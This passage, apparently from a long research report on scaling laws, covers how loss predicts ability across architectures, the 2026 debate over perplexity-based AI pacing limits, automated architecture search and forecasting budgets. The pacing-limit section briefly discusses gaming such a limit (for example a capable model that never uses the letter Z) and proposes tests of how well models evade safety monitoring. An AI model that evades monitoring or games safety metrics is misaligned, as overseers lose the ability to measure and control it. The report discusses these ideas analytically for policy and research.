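Such a difference could go unnoticed in the Ling team's matched pair of models. Ling-mini-beta nearly matched its dense counterpart's training loss with about one-seventh of the active parameters. It had 57 training tokens per total parameter, compared with 164 for the dense model. Nakamura's findings suggest the Ling-mini-beta model should be better at recalling facts and could be worse at reasoning. Its average benchmark score was 1.5 points higher, but an average over many tests can hide better results on one kind of task and worse results on another.

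The size of the reasoning penalty matters for long-range forecasts because developers can make their models sparser as budgets grow. Tian and colleagues' law predicts a fast-growing compute-equivalent gain when they do, but that gain applies only to loss. If reasoning depends separately on active compute, a forecaster who applies the whole gain to reasoning will overestimate how well the models reason.

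### Recall and the limits of an average

Linear-recurrent models have a different weakness, recall. Yet xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute. A recurrent model can therefore have a lower loss than a transformer and still be worse at recall.

Two models could have the same loss while one was much worse at finding a clause in a contract, because few tokens depend on exact recall. In the government reports that Qiao and colleagues studied, a model that did one nat worse on every token that clearly needed distant text would have an average loss only 0.006 nats higher. At the Chinchilla exponent, with a reducible loss of 1 nat, a design could make up that difference with a compute saving of 4 percent.

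The most extreme example so far is Tay and colleagues' MLP-Mixer, which scored 19 points lower on SuperGLUE than a transformer with the same pretraining loss. It also shows that an architecture can fit its training data well and still have a different relationship between loss and task performance, a possibility that Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open. However, Tay and colleagues trained their models further on each task before testing them, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs directly, so the two studies measure somewhat different things.

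### When a hybrid beats its loss forecast

Loss can also understate how much a new architecture improves task performance. Olmo Hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens than Olmo 3, a transformer, to reach the same loss on Common Crawl text, but 49 percent fewer to reach the same MMLU score. If both models followed the same curve relating loss to MMLU score, the two reductions would be equal. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have expected the hybrid to match Olmo 3's MMLU score with 65 percent of the tokens, but it needed only 51 percent.

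The hybrid's extra advantage on MMLU might arise because recurrent layers help more with what MMLU tests than with ordinary web text. It could equally come from measuring loss on Common Crawl, since loss on textbooks might have predicted the MMLU score better. Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and the comparison covers only one pair of models, so the advantage may not extend to other tests or other hybrids.

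The error is also modest compared with the uncertainty in the first step, estimating the loss. The loss forecast overstated the tokens needed to match the MMLU score by a factor of 1.27, while Merrill and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the hybrid's token saving at 70 billion parameters runs from 0.71 to 5.81. A poor loss estimate is probably the bigger risk for broad knowledge tests, but the second step, inferring ability from loss, could be the weaker one for recall and for reasoning in very sparse models.

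### Predicting from individual tokens

If averaging hides differences between models, a predictor could use the losses on individual tokens instead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this with a neural network called NeuNeu, which takes token-level losses and the task accuracies measured so far in a training run and predicts later accuracies. NeuNeu learns the shape of the curve from examples, without assuming in advance that it is an S-curve or a straight line.

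Two models with the same average loss can have very different losses on the few tokens that depend on distant text. NeuNeu can account for this difference, so it directly addresses the problem with recall. LongPPL, which Qiao and colleagues used to score hybrids on long texts, is a hand-built measure with a similar purpose.

The paper reports that NeuNeu transfers to tasks and architectures it had not seen. How much this helps with a new design depends on how much those architectures differed from the ones it was trained on. Success on a recurrent model after training only on transformers would be stronger evidence than success on another family of dense transformers. NeuNeu also needs some accuracies from the new model, and these are least informative when a small model still scores near chance. It is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run that has begun to show an ability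 than to forecasting an ability before it appears.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4. At that loss, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

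On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step, and pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress. In a commentary under the same title, Downes (2026) objected that limits that keep moving do not limit anything.

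Pachocki also published measurements for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss accounts for improvements in architecture, data and training methods, and this advantage has become large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs, far less than outsiders had estimated. A compute limit based on those estimates would have been too loose.

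Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, including for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

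Faisal reports the figures behind the objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances by 16.6 points a year, so 22 points is about 16 months of progress if the two versions of the index share a scale. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

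Loss can still be informative despite these figures. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored higher. Over longer periods, though, the link between loss and ability can nearly disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training.

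Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the log-perplexity of the pretrained model it was built on. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress did not require a lower perplexity.

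If the same holds at the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because companies under such a limit would put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits.

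According to Faisal, Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound. That fits the evidence for models of similar design, since reinforcement learning adds ability beyond what pretraining provides. Across architectures, even the lower bound is doubtful. The MLP-Mixer had the same pretraining loss as a much more able transformer, and a recurrent model could meet a perplexity threshold but fail at recall that any transformer with that loss would manage. The loss-to-loss experiments also covered only pretraining, so they don't show whether two designs with equal loss would gain equally from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards long chains of reasoning, so the gain may depend heavily on how well a model uses its own earlier text.

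Some new designs would not have a comparable perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that stops training its models to predict the next token and has them fill in hidden words instead, or that changes its tokenizer in an unusual way. They also note that a model could be extremely capable and never use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on ordinary text. An auditor could easily spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for sound technical reasons.

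Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of how well models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI contributes to the pace of AI research. The capability score would reflect an architecture's particular strengths and the effects of reinforcement learning. But developers can obtain it only after training the model, whereas they can forecast loss from much smaller runs.

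## What automated architecture search selects for when it tests small models

Developers also use small models to choose an architecture. An automated search tries dozens or thousands of designs, so it trains each one only briefly and keeps those that do best. A low loss in a small model is weak evidence of how fast the loss will fall as the model grows. In the best-documented searches, researchers measured the scaling curve only after choosing a design, or not at all.

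### One cycle of ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design and test linear-recurrent layers. The baseline is DeltaNet, which erases and writes entries in its state as Gated DeltaNet does, but without Gated DeltaNet's fading of those entries.

In each cycle, one language model takes a parent design from the ten best so far, reads notes on earlier experiments and on relevant papers, and writes the code for a modified layer. Automatic checks reject near-copies of earlier designs and code that would let the model see the tokens it has to predict. The system then trains a 20-million-parameter model with the new layer on 1 billion tokens. A debugging model repairs code that crashes, and a monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline. The finished model gets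 the score

fitness = [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's rating] / 3

where σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. A further model writes up what the experiment suggests, and the 50 highest-scoring designs form the pool for later cycles.

The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because a gap that large probably means that information about the answers has leaked. The precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's loss is 13 percent below the LSTM's at 10^17 FLOPs, about the budget of one ASI-Arch run, so a search that started from the LSTM and followed this rule would have discarded the transformer.

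Of 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at a larger size, kept 105 and trained five at a third size:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOPs per run (6ND) | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 50 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,773 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | 3 | 2 × 10^18 | about 150 |
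| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 12 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5 |

No scaling curve was fitted to the runs. They span three orders of magnitude of compute, but the ratio of tokens to parameters changes too much between stages for them to trace a compute-optimal frontier.

### How well the small test predicted the larger one

The published losses for the 105 selected designs show how much the 20-million-parameter test revealed. The improvements below are averages over Gated DeltaNet, the stronger baseline:

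| Group | Improvement at 20 million parameters | Improvement at 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lowest losses at 20 million | 0.23 nats | 0.051 nats |
| All 105 designs | 0.16 nats | 0.050 nats |
| Ten highest losses at 20 million | 0.07 nats | 0.029 nats |

Designs that barely beat the baseline in the small test tended to do worse than the rest in the larger test, at 340 million parameters. But the ten best designs in the small test did no better than average in the larger one, and the design that came first in the small test ranked about 90th out of 105.

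The advantage also shrank more than parallel curves would predict. With a loss floor of 1.9 nats, a constant proportional gap would have fallen from 0.16 to about 0.10 nats, but the actual gap fell to 0.05. The comparison is rough because the larger models trained on so few tokens per parameter. The search models were also a poor test of the layers, since the vocabulary table takes up about 13 million of their 20 million parameters.

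Part of the remaining advantage may come from extra computation. ASI-Arch trains every design on the same number of tokens, regardless of how much compute each token takes. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long to train as Gated DeltaNet. At the Chinchilla exponent, that much extra compute would lower the reducible loss by 3 to 6 percent, compared with the selected designs' average advantage of about 3 percent at 340 million parameters. Better-optimised code might reduce the difference in training time.

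### Fewer designs and larger models

A system from October 2026 uses far more resources on each candidate. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. In each round, a scheduler picks one of these agents to propose a design, favouring agents with recent successes but sometimes choosing less-tested ones. Two reviewing agents assess the proposal, and another writes the code.

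The team trained 63 designs in 80 rounds. Each design had about 150 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and was trained with 1.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, 130 times the compute of an ASI-Arch search run. Designs that needed more compute per token got fewer tokens, so the comparison did not favour extra computation. Each design's score was its average improvement over the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, in language modelling, common-sense questions and retrieval.

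The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, keeps the baseline's table and adds a second memory, a single vector that contributes the same information to every query. When a new token arrives, the model corrects the vector first and then uses the table to fit the remaining error.

Liu and colleagues tested the winning design at 1.3 billion parameters, with about fifty times the search compute, but did not fit a scaling curve. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its log-perplexity advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.032 to 0.020 nats per word. If the two designs had parallel scaling curves with the Chinchilla exponent, the advantage would have shrunk to about 0.017. The result is therefore consistent with a constant compute gain, but it comes from one training run per design at each size, all with the same learning rate.

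The retrieval scores show the risk of selection more clearly. The winner beat the baseline by 50 percent to 29 percent on the search's retrieval test, but only by 30 to 26 on the full test at the same model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the full-test scores were 67.3 and 66.9.

The search test gave the model the first token of the answer and, at each step after that, the correct preceding tokens. The full test made the model write the whole answer. The search had therefore partly selected for the ability to continue an answer rather than find it. On the simplest task with 4,000-token texts, the winner scored 98 percent in the search test and 1 percent in the full test, where the baseline scored 19 percent.

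### Primer and its scaling curves

*Primer* (So et al., 2021), an earlier search, did measure how its savings changed with model size. It evolved transformer code from basic operations such as addition and convolution, testing about 25,000 candidates at about 35 million parameters. Most of the winner's gain came from squaring the output of the activation function in the feed-forward part and adding a short convolution after the projections that produce queries, keys and values.

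So and colleagues then trained Primer and several transformers at sizes from 23 to 385 million parameters. With the best model size at each budget, the curves were roughly parallel. If Primer needs b times less compute to match a transformer trained with compute c, it saves

s = c·(1 − 1/b)

The number of FLOPs saved, s, grows with compute, as the paper describes, but the compute-equivalent gain, b, stays constant.

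Two larger experiments gave gains of 4.2-fold at 537 million parameters and 3-fold at 1.9 billion. These figures do not show that the gain grows along the frontier. The models trained on roughly 2,000 and 1,000 tokens per parameter, and a fixed-size model's loss flattens as training continues. A better design then needs an ever smaller fraction of the baseline's compute to match it. Overtraining the baseline can therefore inflate such comparisons, as So and colleagues warn. Against a transformer with more modern components, the 4.2-fold gain fell to about 2-fold.

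The design that won the search made the feed-forward part 12 times as wide as the model instead of 4 times. Because this change helped dramatically at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, So and colleagues left it out of Primer. They discovered that the benefit shrank only because they tested larger models after the search.

### Why one budget cannot reveal the slope

Suppose a search compares two designs with the same floor, and their reducible losses are 40·C^−0.080 for design A and 64.9·C^−0.090 for design B:

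| Compute | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOPs | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 10^21 FLOPs | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10^25 FLOPs | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At 10^18 FLOPs, architecture B needs 2.2 times as much compute as architecture A to reach the same loss, so the search discards it. The curves cross near 10^21 FLOPs, and by 10^25 A needs 2.8 times as much compute as B. Nobody will discover this because B is no longer a candidate. Repeating the test at 10^18 would not help, since A is better at that scale.

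In a search that tests small models, changes that help only small models, like Primer's wide feed-forward part, look the same as changes that help at every size. They lower the loss at the search budget but make the scaling curve shallower, so the winners will include too many shallow curves. If a curve's height at the search budget were unrelated to its slope, the winners would have average slopes.

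The extrapolation is also so long that small differences in the exponent matter. Between ASI-Arch's search budget and 10^25 FLOPs, a difference of 0.005 in the exponent changes the relative reducible loss by about 9 percent. That is more than the 105 selected designs gained in the small test, where they beat Gated DeltaNet by roughly 6 percent of the reducible loss.

### Choosing the best of many noisy results

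The best score in a large search is usually partly luck. ASI-Arch tested its small models on 500 questions from each benchmark. If models made mistakes independently, the chance error in an average over seven benchmarks would be about 0.8 points, and the luckiest of 1,773 equally good designs would score nearly 3 points above its true level. The highest-scoring of the 105 designs led Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points in the small-model test and by 1.3 points at 340 million parameters.

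The five finalists show a similar pattern at 1.3 billion parameters. They beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues reasonably take the gain on new benchmarks as evidence that the designs did not merely overfit, but the drop suggests that selection inflated the first figure.

Noise in the loss is a smaller problem. If a measured loss varies by 0.01 nats, the luckiest of 1,773 results would be too low by about 0.034 nats, much less than the average advantage of 0.16 nats.

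Human researchers also choose what to publish from many attempts, and the improvements they report often fail to replicate. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published transformer changes in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small, added parameters, slowed the model down, or were originally developed in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an earlier automated search, was in a group of architectures that generally did poorly.

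Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which could have hurt unusual designs, so they tried 25 configurations of one such design, the Universal Transformer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 still underperformed.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They calculate that 19 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 62 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. After they corrected for this, only two changes still counted as improvements. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds, which a loss curve fitted to small models would not have predicted.

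The other results at 3 billion parameters resemble ASI-Arch's. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, but those ranked first and sixth at 1.2 billion swapped places. Primer's squared activation, one of the seven, gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion, too little to remain significant after the correction, and 0.9 at 3 billion. Seven changes, each trained once, are too few to establish how rankings change in general, and all seven gains depend on the same single baseline run.

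### Scoring several sizes

A search could avoid much of this by testing every candidate at several budgets. The five-budget test that Wang and colleagues propose for new architectures gives an idea of the cost. The table applies it to as many candidates as ASI-Arch tried:

| Test for each candidate | FLOPs per candidate | FLOPs for 1,773 candidates | Share of a 10^25 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|
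| One ASI-Arch search run | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| One model at each of five budgets, 10^18 to 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.6% |
| Four to six model sizes at each budget | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10^20 | 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^24 | 10 to 15% |
| The same, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 160 to 250% |

An academic group could not run even the smallest five-budget test at this scale, since testing two designs would use more compute than ASI-Arch's whole search stage. A leading developer could easily run it. In the example above, finding design B would save about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs on one large run, many times the compute needed to test all 1,773 candidates. Primer's search used 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, and So and colleagues estimate that the winning design saved nine times as much in a single 1.9-billion-parameter comparison.

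A search can reduce the compute needed by testing all candidates at one size and fitting curves only for the best hundred, although this would still discard design B if it missed the first cut. It can also add four smaller runs at about 30, 10, 3 and 1 percent of the original compute, which together add only 44 percent to the compute used. For ASI-Arch, however, the smallest run would use only about 10^15 FLOPs, where tuning errors and the vocabulary table could easily hide the slope.

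In the example, the five-budget test would probably detect the difference, because the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.10 nats at 10^18 FLOPs to 0.02 at 10^20. If the curves were parallel, the gap at 10^20 would be 0.07.

Choosing the steepest of many curves also introduces selection bias. With random errors of 0.01 nats and a known floor, a slope fitted to the five budgets has an error of about 0.002. Among 1,000 equally steep designs, the one that looks steepest would then appear about 0.007 too steep. Extrapolated over five more orders of magnitude of compute, that error more than doubles the design's projected compute gain. Checking its slope would require new runs that weren't used to select it.

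A search also tends to collect the wrong data for fitting a scaling law. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of choosing training runs to predict good settings for a larger budget. At every search budget tested, random search gave better predictions than CARBS, a method that concentrates its runs around the best results so far. Such predictions were also very sensitive to choices in the method.

ASI-Arch, Primer and the system from Liu and colleagues all score each candidate at a single budget. Other systems have scaled up the designs they found. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) searches for hybrid architectures at small scale and then enlarges the best ones. Its designs had lower validation loss than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, and 8 billion is the largest size among these systems.

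In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to arrange attention, feed-forward and Mamba blocks in models with millions of parameters, then scaled the resulting designs up to as many as 3 billion. Scripps AI Enablement's summary of the work, *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, reports that one design scales 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2. If this means its exponent is 54 percent higher, the difference is larger than the 39 percent that Gundlach and colleagues measured between transformers and LSTMs. A difference that large from rearranging familiar blocks would need very strong evidence.

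A single law can also be fitted to a whole family of designs. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) fits one to more than 100 training runs that vary depth, width, sparsity and feed-forward size. The law explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among designs left out of the fit. A search can then use the formula to choose a design without training every candidate. But the formula has no variable for a new kind of layer, and it assumes fixed training compute, so it does not show how designs compare at other amounts of compute.

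### How unfamiliar the designs are

Most designs that automated searches have found are new combinations of known parts. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify where the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs came from. It attributed 52 percent to published research, 38 percent to the system's own earlier experiments and 10 percent to original invention. Among the 105 selected designs, the share attributed to original invention was 7 percent. These designs relied heavily on long-established components such as gates and convolutions. Context-First DeltaNet also builds on earlier work that combined a vector with a table.

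The search rules encourage this. Liu and colleagues let their agents change only the recurrent layer, and kept the depth, width and feed-forward part fixed. The search by So and colleagues allowed almost any program, but 78 percent of random programs of the same length as a transformer's failed within five minutes of training, so it had to start from copies of the transformer. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a network with interchangeable slots, and a conventional algorithm then searches through the combinations.

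Xu and colleagues turned the patterns in ASI-Arch's winning designs into rules and applied them to three other recurrent designs at 340 million parameters, with mixed results. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba-2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had started about two points behind the other two and the change brought it level with them, so it seems more likely that the rules supplied a part GLA was missing than that they offered a new way to scale.

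For an architecture that recombines existing parts, the exponents of its closest relatives are a reasonable first guess. Primer's roughly parallel curves support this, and the two sizes of Context-First DeltaNet support it more weakly. The guess can still fail when familiar parts interact, as with the Mamba-2 hybrid that lost its lead over the transformer in the Olmo experiments.

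## How much fresh testing a new architecture needs before a forecast

A developer forecasting the performance of a full-size model with a new architecture has to decide how much of the transformer's scaling law to reuse. That depends on how far the design departs from ones that researchers have already scaled. Changing a component, such as the activation function, leaves most of the model as it was. Changing the family, for example from dense layers to mixture-of-experts layers or from attention to a hybrid, alters how the model uses compute, but researchers have published scaling curves for similar models. For an unfamiliar design, no comparable curves exist.

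### What carries over

| Part of the forecast | Changed component | Changed family | Unfamiliar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Reuse | Reuse the form, refit the constants | Compare several formulas on held-out runs |
| Learning-rate and batch-size rules | Reuse | Refit the constants | Search at several sizes |
| Split between size and data | Reuse | Measure | Measure |
| Coefficients | Measure | Measure | Measure |
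| Exponents | Reuse, but check for a trend | Start from the closest relative | Measure |
| Floor | Reuse | Reuse, but test long texts separately | Try a range of values |
| Link from loss to task scores | Reuse | Recheck recall and reasoning | Measure |

The form of the scaling law is the safest part to reuse. The coupled formula, in which size and data reinforce each other, fitted both architectures that Wang and colleagues tested. But the strength of the coupling varied, with an exponent of 0.51 for the Qwen3.5 hybrid and 0.40 for OLMo3, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 in earlier studies of other models.

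Rules for batch size carry over better than rules for the learning rate. Wang and colleagues compared their two rules with two from earlier work. For a model of fixed size, the best batch size grows with the amount of data, D, as D^0.46 to D^0.57 in all four. The best learning rate falls as D^−0.15 for their own two designs but rises as D^0.09 and D^0.31 in the earlier work. The studies used different optimizers and schedules, so architecture may not be the cause, but a developer can't borrow a learning-rate rule when the rules disagree on whether the rate should rise or fall with more data.

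Mixture-of-experts models need their own constants. Tian and colleagues found that at large compute budgets these models do best with much bigger batches than dense models, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch.

The company Reflection reused only part of the earlier rules for setting the learning rate when it trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took from earlier work how the best learning rate changes with batch size and training length, but fitted the constant and the effect of model size to its own small runs.

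Earlier comparisons suggest how wrong an exponent borrowed from another architecture might be. Fitted frontier exponents for mixture-of-experts models are 2 to 10 percent higher than those for dense models, while the LSTM's exponent was 28 percent lower than the transformer's. It is therefore reasonable to allow for a 10 percent error for a change like that from dense to mixture-of-experts, and a larger error for an unfamiliar design. The loss floor can be reused only if the evaluation text and tokenizer stay the same, and small runs can't confirm it.

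### How an error grows with distance

Suppose a developer has measured the reducible loss accurately at one budget and extrapolates it over m orders of magnitude of compute. If the exponent γ is wrong by δ, the forecast of the reducible loss is wrong by a factor of 10^(mδ). Converting this to compute means raising it to the power 1/γ, so the error in equivalent compute is

10^(mδ/γ)

If a developer knows an exponent of 0.10 to within 0.005, and anchors the forecast six orders of magnitude of compute below the target, the predicted reducible loss could be off by a factor of 10^0.03, or 7 percent. That is equivalent to a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, in compute in either direction. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs might perform as the forecast predicts for 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOPs.

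| Distance from the anchor | Exponent off by 0.002 | Off by 0.005 | Off by 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 100-fold | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 10,000-fold | 1.20 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Estimating the exponent to within 0.005 is optimistic for a new design whose loss floor is unknown. Merrill and colleagues' intervals for the size exponent were many times wider than that.

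A large test run reduces the forecast error even without a better estimate of the exponent. In the table, moving the anchor from a millionth of the target to a hundredth cuts the error from 2.0 to 1.26.

### A test programme

The developer starts by fixing the data, the tokenizer and the way of counting compute, then finds or trains a set of transformers that match on all three. A full training run often repeats some of its data. Beam's run, for example, used its code 2.3 times on average. A small model drawing on the same collection would repeat almost nothing, so Reflection shrank the collection for each smaller model until every size repeated its data about as often as the final model.

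Next, the developer searches for the best learning rate and batch size at three or more model sizes, so that tuning errors don't distort the exponent. The models should not be too small, because Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. That threshold is 25 times the size of the models in ASI-Arch's search.

The developer then trains a ladder, a series of models at increasing compute budgets. For a new family or an unfamiliar design, the developer needs to train several model sizes at each budget to find the best split between model size and training data. Repeating a few runs with different random seeds measures the noise.

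Next, the developer fits the results twice, once with free exponents and once with the transformer's exponents, leaving the largest run out of both fits. If the transformer's exponents predict that run's loss as well as the free ones do, the developer has some reason to prefer them, since they give a narrower forecast. But the test is not very sensitive. At ten times the largest fitted scale, an exponent error of 0.005 changes a reducible loss of 0.8 nats by only 0.009, and measured loss can vary by that much at random on some datasets.

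After the check, the developer adds the held-out run to the fit and states the forecast as a range of equivalent compute. The range should cover the forecasts produced with free and shared exponents, the plausible floors and at least two formulas.

Here is a rough budget for a target of 10^25 FLOPs, with each cost as a share of the final run:

| Stage | Changed component | Changed family | Unfamiliar design |
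|---|---|---|---|
| 16 combinations of settings at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs | none | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Ladder of five budgets from 10^20 to 10^22 | 0.14% (one size each) | 0.72% (five sizes each) | 0.72% (five sizes each) |
| Larger single runs | none | 1% (10^23) | 4% (10^23 and 3 × 10^23) |
| Total | 0.14% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Distance from the largest run to the target | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 33-fold |

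Training a matching transformer ladder could double these costs if the developer doesn't already have one. The largest runs account for most of the cost, so dropping the smaller ones would save little.

Reflection's use of compute seems to have been similar. By the 6ND rule, Beam's pretraining used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. The largest test model had about 6 billion active parameters, and the final model had 23.4 billion. If all the models trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, the largest test model used about 7 percent of the final compute. That assumption fits the report's figure of four orders of magnitude for the whole range.

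The share of compute used for testing is much larger for small projects. Wang and colleagues used 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs to find good settings for a 1-billion-parameter hybrid, about eleven times the compute used for one complete training run.

Once the full run begins, the developer can update the forecast. The raw loss partway through is a poor guide because the learning rate is still high. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, runs with lower learning rates were ahead during the main phase, and the run with the learning rate they eventually chose overtook them only when the rate was lowered at the end. A better check is to train a copy of the model on 5 percent more tokens while lowering its learning rate to zero, as Merrill and colleagues did at the end of each measured stretch. Doing this a tenth of the way through would add about 0.5 percent to the run's compute.

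These checks mostly test the data penalty, since the model's size is now fixed. If the data penalty behaves as forecast, a constant gap between measured and predicted loss suggests an error in the floor or the size penalty. The developer can then correct the final forecast by the same amount.

### How well forecasts have worked

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. This was good evidence that a long extrapolation can work within one design. More recent checks include hybrids:

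| Model | Design | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2.6 billion parameters (Wang) | Hybrid | 4.4 times | 0.31% too high |
| OLMo3, 3.4 billion (Wang) | Transformer | 9.8 times | 0.49% too low |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion (Merrill) | Hybrid | about 240 times | 0.28% too high |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion (Merrill) | Transformer | about 250 times | 0.28% too low |
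| Olmo 3, 32 billion (Merrill) | Transformer | about 1,100 times | 1.69% too high |

The small errors at 7 billion parameters are impressive because Merrill and colleagues' fits used models of up to about 1 billion, and the full-size models had somewhat different learning-rate schedules. However, the Olmo 3 models already existed, so those two rows are a check of the fit rather than a forecast. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, froze their formula before training the larger models.

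A forecast error that is a small percentage of total loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a loss of 2.02 nats, and the floor in the transformer fit is 1.65, so only 0.37 nats were reducible. The forecast was too high by 0.034 nats, or 9 percent of the reducible loss. At the fit's frontier exponent of 0.115, the model matched the loss forecast for 2.1 times its compute.

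Even this conversion depends on the floor. If the floor were actually 1.87, the top of its 95 percent interval, the same miss would be 23 percent of the reducible loss. For the 7-billion-parameter hybrid, the 0.28 percent error is 0.006 nats, equivalent to a difference of about 10 percent in compute.

Predicting the difference between two designs is harder than predicting either loss. At 7 billion parameters, the forecast was 0.006 nats too high for the hybrid and 0.006 too low for the transformer. Each error was small, but together they made the hybrid's predicted advantage about 0.02 nats, when the measured advantage was about 0.03.

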